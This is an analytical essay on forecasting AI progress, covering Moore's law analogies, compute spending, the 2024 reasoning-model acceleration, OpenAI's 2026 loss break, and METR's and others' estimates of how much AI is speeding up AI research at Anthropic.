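Moore's law also depended on growing research effort, so the contrast with chips is weaker than it first looks. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7 percent a year. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

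The industry also planned for Moore's law to continue. From the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps of the techniques each generation would need, and a company that fell behind schedule risked losing customers to one that kept to it. The law was thus partly a target that companies spent money to meet, but forecasts based on it were still accurate for several decades after 1975.

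In an online debate among AI forecasters, one participant used this history to defend extending straight-line trends over time. He compared three ways of predicting progress in semiconductors up to about 2010. The industry's annual revenue and investment fitted poorly, cumulative investment fitted much better, and the calendar date fitted slightly better still. Allowing three years for investment to take effect made no important difference. He concluded that a forecaster in 1990 who tried to correct Moore's law for expected changes in spending would probably have done worse than one who simply extended the line.

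Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment would not at least bend a trend that a huge change would break. One explanation offered was that much progress is serial. Engineers must finish one step before they can start the next, so extra money does little to shorten the sequence. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on today's chips, fits this description. Researchers demonstrated an early form in 1986, but chip makers needed decades of further engineering to use it in mass production.

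Opposing effects may also have cancelled out. Improvements became harder to find, but engineers could design new chips with the more powerful computers that earlier chips had made possible. In the semiconductor data, later doublings of cumulative investment brought more doublings of performance than earlier ones did, the opposite of what one would expect if the industry were running out of ideas.

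The comparison is only weak evidence that time matters more than money. Cumulative investment grows smoothly, like cumulative production in Lafond and colleagues' tests, so investment and time would probably fit the data about equally well whichever was the real cause. Data from after 2010 could have helped to separate the two, and the participant who made the comparison expected cumulative investment to fit better with those years included. But he thought this would be because companies invested less once Moore's law was already failing, in which case slower progress caused the fall in investment.

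A third participant doubted that chips were the right comparison for time horizons. Chip manufacturing is an industrial process that improves with experience, whereas a model's abilities depend directly on how much compute its developer uses. A chip maker that freezes its budget keeps its factories and what its engineers have learned, so it can go on improving. An AI developer that freezes its budget also keeps its methods, but it can no longer make each training run several times larger than the last, except as chips get cheaper.

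### How long spending can outgrow the economy

The clearest difference between the two cases is how fast spending has to rise. Research effort on chips grew by about 7 percent a year, or a little over a fifth in three years. At 70 percent a year, total spending on AI infrastructure grows almost fivefold in three years, and Anthropic's compute bill, at its recent pace, would grow 64-fold. Research is only part of what chip makers invest, but the gap is still very large.

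An industry can sustain such growth while it is small. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1 percent of gross world product. If it were 1 percent in 2027 and grew 70 percent a year, it would be about 5 percent in 2030. If the whole industry quadrupled its compute every year, as OpenAI has recently done, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year even with better chips, and would reach about 19 percent of today's world product in 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI begins to accelerate the economy dramatically.

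Epoch AI's pages differ in emphasis on how soon this matters. *Trends in AI* says growth in training compute, training costs and data centres appears set to continue through 2030, while the analysis of frontier labs forecasts that the industry will enter a new regime within a few years. Both could be right for a while, because a company can give its largest training run a bigger share of its chips even after growth in its total compute has begun to slow.

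Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing, because companies would keep adding chips to those they already had, and each new generation would provide more computing power for the same money. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If that relationship held, a flat budget that bought 49 percent more compute each year would double the horizon about every 21 months instead of every seven.

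If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from 2026 to 2030, it will increase 625-fold. Better chips, at 1.49-fold a year, would provide about a fivefold increase over the four years. Companies would have to achieve the remaining factor of about 127 by spending more on each training run, using larger budgets or money that now goes to experiments and serving customers.

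## What happens to a trend when the source of progress changes?

Developers have changed both how much computing power they buy and what they use it for. Until 2024, most gains in language models came from larger and better pretraining runs. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning when models are used then became the main sources of progress, and in 2026 OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again. A forecaster who extends a trend across such a change assumes that the new source will raise capability as fast as the old one did.

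### From pretraining to reasoning and back

GPT-4 came from a very large pretraining run and led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The top score hardly rose during that year, from 126 points for GPT-4 to 127 for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of April 2024. Epoch AI notes that no model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. It scored about seven points more than GPT-4o, which was four months older, and the full o1 added another seven in December. Together, these gains were about twice the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, even though pretraining loss hardly changed.

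Mowshowitz says pretraining gains returned with GPT-5.3 in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that pretraining had never stopped working and had only become less exciting than reinforcement learning. The larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, which supports this. But OpenAI's other models before 2026 barely improved on GPT-4's loss, so pretraining contributed little to their progress, even if it could have contributed more.

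### Why the old slope need not hold

Suppose that capability, C, depends on two drivers:

C = k₁ · x₁ + k₂ · x₂

Here x₁ is the logarithm of pretraining compute and x₂ is the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. The constants k₁ and k₂ are the capability gained per unit of each. If x₁ grows by g₁ a year and x₂ by g₂, capability rises by k₁ · g₁ + k₂ · g₂ a year. While developers did little reinforcement learning, the slope of capability over time reflected only k₁ · g₁, so even a perfect fit to those years would give no information about k₂ or g₂.

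A new source of progress can also grow much faster at first than it can later. If a developer uses 1 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, it can increase reinforcement learning compute 100-fold and only about double its total compute. The two are then equal, and another 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute would make the total about 50 times larger. A trend measured during the first expansion is therefore a poor guide to later growth.

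The change in 2024 would have caused a large forecasting error. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, almost twice the earlier pace, which was therefore 7 or 8 points a year. Extending the earlier pace from GPT-4 Turbo gives a score of about 139 for November 2025, but the best model that month, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154. At roughly five points per doubling of the time horizon, the forecast would have been about three doublings too low.

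### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether progress had really sped up or had only seemed to. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics exams, and an index of results on WeirdML. For each of these four metrics, the researchers fitted eight curves, where y is the metric and t is the time in years:

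| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break | The program decides whether and when the pace changed |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
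| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | The pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at the date t₀ |

Since the time horizon is already in logarithms, a straight line for it means exponential growth, and the exponential curve means something faster still.

The researchers compared the curves with expanding-window tests, a form of hindcasting. They fitted each curve to the earliest data, forecast the later results, then added one more observation and repeated this. The first forecasts used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The researchers decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each forecast's data ended.

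They also prepared the data in four ways, because companies now release models more often, which crowds the chart and can make progress look faster. One version included only record-setting models, another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two gave every day equal weight. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

The reasoning split forecast best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on individual metrics, so the study doesn't establish an exact growth rate. This seriously limits long-range forecasts, because the split's two straight lines and a hyperbola can nearly match for six months and differ enormously after three years.

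Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, and a single line fitted the data best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The three metrics that accelerated mostly measure programming and mathematics, where companies can use reinforcement learning most easily because a program can check the answers. Progress in work that is harder to check, such as legal advice, may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI also warns that "reasoning" is a loose label, because developers increased both reinforcement learning and the computation models use to answer questions over the same few months.

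Forecasters could not have used the reasoning split to predict the change it describes, because in August 2024 there were no public reasoning models to draw the second line through. A forecaster who allowed for some unknown new driver would still have had to guess when it would arrive and how strong it would be.

### How large were the breaks of 2024?

A separate Epoch AI analysis estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. The April date is probably inexact, because the analysis fits two lines that have to meet. Such lines cannot represent a sudden jump, and they often fit one better when the bend comes before it. If the date were exact, reasoning models couldn't explain the speedup, because o1-preview came out five months later. The two speedups also differ in size, though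 they would be the same percentage if five ECI points always corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon.

In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI came from one company, OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast, and because they were the best models for a while, the industry's record scores rose faster too. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Because that rate had been slightly higher than OpenAI's to begin with, Anthropic then caught up.

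Many commentators attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that help with research. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later. This remains a conjecture because the data for a single company are sparse. It matters for forecasts because, if each company gets one such boost, the industry's trend can speed up twice even though no company did, and reinforcement learning may not speed it up a third time.

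### The case that reasoning was a passing boost

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data fitted a coming plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They used the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. To these they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off:

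h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁ · d + δ₂)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where h is half of γ. METR had reported that on a sigmoid this point would be far in the future, but Ge and colleagues estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison is biased towards the sigmoid, because METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, whereas measuring error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the most recent models. A curve that put GPT-4's horizon at 8 minutes instead of 4 would be wrong by a factor of two but would add only about 1 to the mean squared error.

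Their second model explains why a plateau might follow years of apparently exponential growth. It multiplies the contributions of the base model, b, and of reasoning, r:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

The base-model component b and the reasoning component r both follow sigmoids, and r applies only to models with reasoning training. On this account, base models improved exponentially while developers scaled up data and model size, but their improvement slowed when further scaling became too expensive, and reasoning training arrived in time to continue the rise. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r.

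Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about products of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Each sigmoid grows roughly exponentially before its inflection point and adds almost nothing to growth afterwards. With two equal sigmoids, the product grows at twice the rate of either one, then at the rate of one alone, and then levels off. The growth rate never rises in this simplified version, whereas the growth of METR's time horizon sped up in 2024. The added 1 in the fitted model lets it reproduce a temporary acceleration, because reasoning can start as a small supplement and then become important.

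The researchers consider continued exponential growth plausible and did not present any of this as a firm forecast. Their main claim is that the METR extrapolation depends on new breakthroughs replacing old ones, which doesn't require their dates to be right.

### What happened after the plateau paper

The single sigmoid failed almost at once. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025. Even if the horizon had doubled by June, a sigmoid with its inflection point that month would level off at about four hours. In January, the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) cited a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues did not include. On 20 February, eleven days after the date on their paper, METR published a figure of 14.5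 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (*AGI Progress Journal*, 2026). METR had changed its set of tasks by then, but that can hardly account for such a large difference.

The two-part model allowed reasoning to keep improving quickly until June 2026, so it needs a more careful check. Its claim that base models were past their steepest growth by late 2024 looks wrong for OpenAI, whose pretraining loss started falling much faster in 2026. The evidence on reasoning is harder to interpret because nobody publishes a measure of r. Epoch AI's *Models* gives the best model of April 2026 an ECI of 162 and the best model of early September 166. That is a rise of about 11 points a year, compared with about 19 between November 2025 and April. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the apparent slowdown could easily be noise.

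METR's results through November 2026 show no plateau. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Comparing that figure with February's 14.5 hours would not give a valid growth rate, because the two come from different tasks.

A slowdown in ordinary work has better support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the horizons forecasters derive from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This fits Epoch AI's warning that the recent acceleration may apply mainly to tasks with checkable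 answers, but it is not the plateau that Ge and colleagues described, because OpenAI's figure still grew.

### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss

The clearest recent break is in the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two line segments to the series, excluding an unreleased internal model, and estimated from the data where the segments meet. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

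The sevenfold figure depends on the baseline. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on the fit. The slow period combines one large improvement with a long stall. Between GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022, and GPT-4 a year later, the loss fell from about 0.99 to 0.91, or 0.08 a year. The pace in 2026 is only about twice the pace of that year, when pretraining was last the main driver.

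The way loss is measured could explain some of the break. Because OpenAI tests its models on code, adding more or better code to the training data could lower the measured loss without improving the models equally on other text. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. In small experiments with methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han found that better data had cut the compute needed 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold.

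The forum commentator gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that publicly known events explain most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then ran several larger training runs on computing power it already had. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so another could have fit in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis, the default that any alternative must improve on, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

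The arithmetic is compatible with gw's account. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.76 in autumn 2026, an average of about 0.04 a year, which is half the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even after the rush of 2026, OpenAI had not returned to the earlier trend, so reaching 0.76 didn't require unusually fast research that year.

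Anthropic's loss curve offers a partial check, since a backlog at OpenAI should not affect another company. Techkoll reports that METR sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026 too, though the change is less pronounced than at OpenAI. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That flat period supports the idea of a stall at OpenAI, but the faster fall at Anthropic suggests that something also sped up pretraining progress at both companies. The cause could be assistance from AI systems, better data or larger runs.

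The explanations lead to very different forecasts. A backlog runs out, after which the loss should return to a slower decline, whereas a lasting improvement in research could sustain the new pace. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, the wait would be:

| Yearly fall in loss | Time to 0.70 | Time to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022, the pace before the break | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
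| 0.04, the average since GPT-4 | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| 0.156, the pace since February 2026 | 5 months | 6 months |

### Why the capability indices did not break too

METR finds no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index, the MCI. This is surprising if better prediction makes models more capable. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 and the ECI rose by about 7 points. At that ratio, a fall of 0.156 a year should add about 14 points a year, which would account for all of the index's recent growth and leave none to attribute to reinforcement learning.

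One proposed explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggested it in a METR research note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll describes. A model that can find its mistakes and try another approach gains a lot from a longer answer, while another model with the same loss may only repeat itself. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes. Both indices allow models to use output tokens flexibly, so a model can score higher through this skill as well as through better prediction.

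On this view, OpenAI's progress up to 2025 came mainly from better use of tokens, and a larger part of its progress in 2026 came from better prediction. Total progress could then rise steadily while the loss broke sharply from its trend. But for that to happen, improvement in using tokens must have slowed at about the time pretraining sped up, unless a lower loss now brings smaller gains than it did for GPT-4. The two changes could be connected, because a company that moves researchers and chips to pretraining has fewer left for other work. METR offers this explanation as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

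A simpler possibility is that the break is present but hard to see. The industry's best ECI scores come from several companies, while the loss series covers only OpenAI. OpenAI's own best score rose by about 10 points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2, then by about 14 in the nine months to September 2026. This suggests a faster pace, though the increase is far less than sevenfold. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.2 alone spans eight points, so two or three such scores aren't enough to confirm a speedup.

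### Can new drivers keep the total smooth?

Supporters of extrapolation can point out that a trend can outlast any single driver of progress. If each driver follows an S-curve and adds 15 points before it levels off, and a new driver takes over every year, the total still rises by about 15 points a year. A forecaster only has to know that drivers have kept arriving at about the same rate, not which one will come next.

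We can reasonably expect some replacement because companies put their researchers and chips where they see the largest gains, so when one method slows, they work harder on the alternatives. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. Such substitution makes overall progress steadier than progress from each source. The break in OpenAI's loss is the best example so far, because a roughly sevenfold change in one driver had little visible effect on the capability indices.

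But a new source of progress has not always arrived promptly. In the year after GPT-4, pretraining gains slowed, reasoning models were not yet available, and the best ECI score rose by about one point. Once reasoning models arrived, progress was 40 to 90 percent faster than its old pace, depending on the measure. The source of progress in language models has changed only two or three times since 2019, whereas the tests of Moore's law covered dozens of technologies. Two or three changes are too few to estimate how often a new source appears or how long the next gap might be.

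The record is therefore much better evidence that AI will keep improving than that it will improve at a particular speed. At 14 points a year, the best ECI score would rise from 166 in September 2026 to 194 two years later. It would reach about 219 if growth sped up by another 90 percent, and about 181 if growth returned to its pace before 2024.

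## Can a trend be extrapolated when AI speeds up AI research?

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and check training runs. If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating, and extrapolating past results in a straight line would greatly underestimate it. The feedback could also raise the rate of progress only once, after which the trend would be steeper but still straight. The outcome depends on how much of the research AI can do and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

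### A model of the feedback

The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used to study compute slowdowns also describes this feedback. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research input, it is

growth rate of A = c · R^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant, λ again measures how much extra research helps, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Until recently, people and chips supplied nearly all of R. If R grows at a steady rate n, A grows at a steady rate of (λ/β) · n, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

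Now suppose that AI supplies part of the research input:

R = H^(1−φ) · A^φ

H stands for the inputs that don't improve with the algorithms, mainly human staff and the chips for experiments. The weight φ, between 0 and 1, measures how much AI contributes. The formula assumes that a company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting R into the first equation gives

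growth rate of A = c · H^(λ(1−φ)) · A^(φλ−β)

Every improvement in A raises the growth rate if φλ is larger than β, so progress accelerates even when H stays fixed. If φλ is smaller, every improvement lowers the growth rate, and progress slows unless H keeps growing.

For example, let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.3, hold H fixed, and let the first doubling of efficiency take six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(0.3 − 0.6φ) times as long as the one before. The values are only illustrative:

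| Weight of AI, φ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 21 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30 months |
| 0.25 | 6 months | 6.7 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 37 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 7.4 | 9.1 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 47 months |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula reaches infinite efficiency after 32 months. Real algorithms can't do that, so the model must fail before then.

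Companies do keep adding staff and chips. If H grows at a steady rate n and φλ is below β, efficiency settles at a growth rate of

λ(1−φ)n / (β − φλ)

With the same values of λ and β, this is 2n without AI and 4n when φ is one third. If efficiency used to grow threefold a year, it would now grow ninefold a year. AI would have doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, but the new trend would be as steady as the old one, so a measured doubling can't show by itself that progress has begun to compound. However, φ should rise as AI learns to do more kinds of research, so a company could move from a steady trend to an accelerating one.

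### Why chips kept to a straight line

Engineers have long designed new chips on computers built with the previous generation of chips, yet density kept doubling about every two years for decades. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, density grew at a logarithmic rate of about 0.35 a year and the number of researchers at about 0.07. If those researchers were the only input, λ/β would be the ratio of these rates, about 5, which would be high enough for runaway growth if computers took over all the research.

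Computers could simulate a circuit or check a layout, but people still decided what to build, and each new manufacturing process needed years of physical engineering. With a ratio of 5, the trend stays straight as long as φ is below one fifth. If computers already had a weight of one fifth, they were responsible for part of the progress, so the same figures imply a ratio of about 2.8 and the limit on φ rises to 0.36.

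The history of chips is good evidence that a technology can help improve itself for decades without runaway acceleration. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an AI system can take over some of the work that chip companies always needed engineers to do.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free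 tokens. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The part of the case that METR could publish rests mainly on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

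The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Brinsa adds that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. The forum commentator dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep, and found that this matched the data quite well. If both occurred, a forecaster who attributed the whole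 increase to the steeper slope would predict too much progress, because the jump from a new, larger type of model happens only once.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI systems were not yet making highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw early signs that they might.

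Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying it could help other developers go faster. The published scores can show that progress sped up but not why, so readers have to take the 80 percent largely on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own and Anthropic's researchers remain quite uncertain.

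METR's judgement is still some evidence, especially since Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace is a bigger change than it sounds. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument starts from the fact that capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, while only algorithmic progress sped up. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total:

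0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Cotra assumes that AI has made algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster, using a range because both the total speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute matter equally, and only labour has increased, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get 4 to 9 times as much done to produce that speed-up. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' output by perhaps 10.

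Anthropic's staff gave an average of about 12 in informal Slack polls, which is surprisingly close. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people can easily misjudge how much faster they work. Cotra's result also depends heavily on the first number. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, the first two steps would require algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast and researchers to get about 2.6 times as much done.

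Cotra expects the uplift to grow as the models improve. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. A toy calculation shows how compounding can produce such a short forecast. Anthropic made about two years' worth of old progress in the past twelve months. Suppose that it makes the next two years' worth in six months, the next in three, and so on:

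6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

The blocks never add up to more than a year, no matter how many there are. If each block took 80 percent as long as the one before, instead of 50 percent, the total would approach four years. If each took just as long as the last, progress would continue at the new pace. The record contains at most one such speed-up, so nobody can yet estimate the ratio from it.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its predictions within a week of METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a doubled pace, with 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI, means a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (close to 2^0.8). That is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive of their previous forecasts, made less than three months earlier, had put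 the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent.

They mainly forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

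| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of how much research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

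The first three methods assume no further speed-up from automation, so much of the revision comes from the steeper recent trend, and forecasts of 2027 or 2028 do not require compounding. When Lifland and colleagues also required their model to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, its forecasts became later, because runs that meet this requirement usually improve more slowly.

The agreement between the methods is only somewhat reassuring, because several rely on Anthropic's own figures and the last one uses METR's estimate directly. If AI accounted for half of the acceleration instead of 80 percent, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.4 times. If AI's share were 80 percent but the overall pace were METR's lower figure of 1.3 times, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2 times.

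### Did Anthropic get the gain from reinforcement learning late?

nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got OpenAI's boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later would explain the acceleration without any feedback. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents of that time were not good enough. Anthropic's later speed-up was about as large and is visible even on the public ECI, so it may well have the same cause. If the two speed-ups had multiplied, the industry would now be improving four times as fast as it originally did, and it is not.

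METR and nostalgebraist both think that factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025, but they disagree about why progress stayed fast in 2026. OpenAI's models improved along a roughly straight line after their own break in trend, so nostalgebraist sees no need for a second cause at Anthropic. METR attributes the continued speed to AI, but Anthropic redacted some of the evidence METR used to decide between the explanations.

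Some public evidence suggests that reinforcement learning is not the whole explanation. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, yet Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Larger runs or better data could explain that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved on Claude 3.6 at nearly the same loss well before the break, so Anthropic was already gaining from something other than pretraining. But Anthropic may not have used reinforcement learning on a large scale until after Claude 3.7.

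Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so OpenAI should also show a large acceleration if AI assistance is the cause. According to Grendel1209's reading of data OpenAI published in November, researchers' use of coding tools had risen by about 900 percent since July. Lines of code changed per contributor had risen about eightfold, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

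The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of research, since researchers may learn more from one large experiment than from ten small ones. But it is closer than lines of code to what a company wants from research. The figures suggest that something other than writing code had begun to limit the work at OpenAI.

### Limits from compute and experiments

Speeding up one part of a job helps less once the other parts take up most of the time. Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, while everything else is unchanged. A project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54 percent, of its old time, so the researcher works 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the researcher would still work only twice as fast.

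AI can also help with the other half, though less evenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI also expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

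Compute for experiments is likely to be the hardest of these constraints to remove. In Cotra's square-root formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. In practice, researchers can partly compensate by planning experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, but these can't always replace a large training run, particularly if a method shows its advantage only at large scale.

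In Tadepalli's formula, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute 0.45, so φ would be only 0.55 even if AI did all the human work. With the earlier values of λ and β, φλ would be 0.33, barely above β at 0.3. Five doublings would take 29 months with a fixed stock of chips, compared with 21 months when φ is 1. If β were 0.35, it would exceed φλ and progress would fade.

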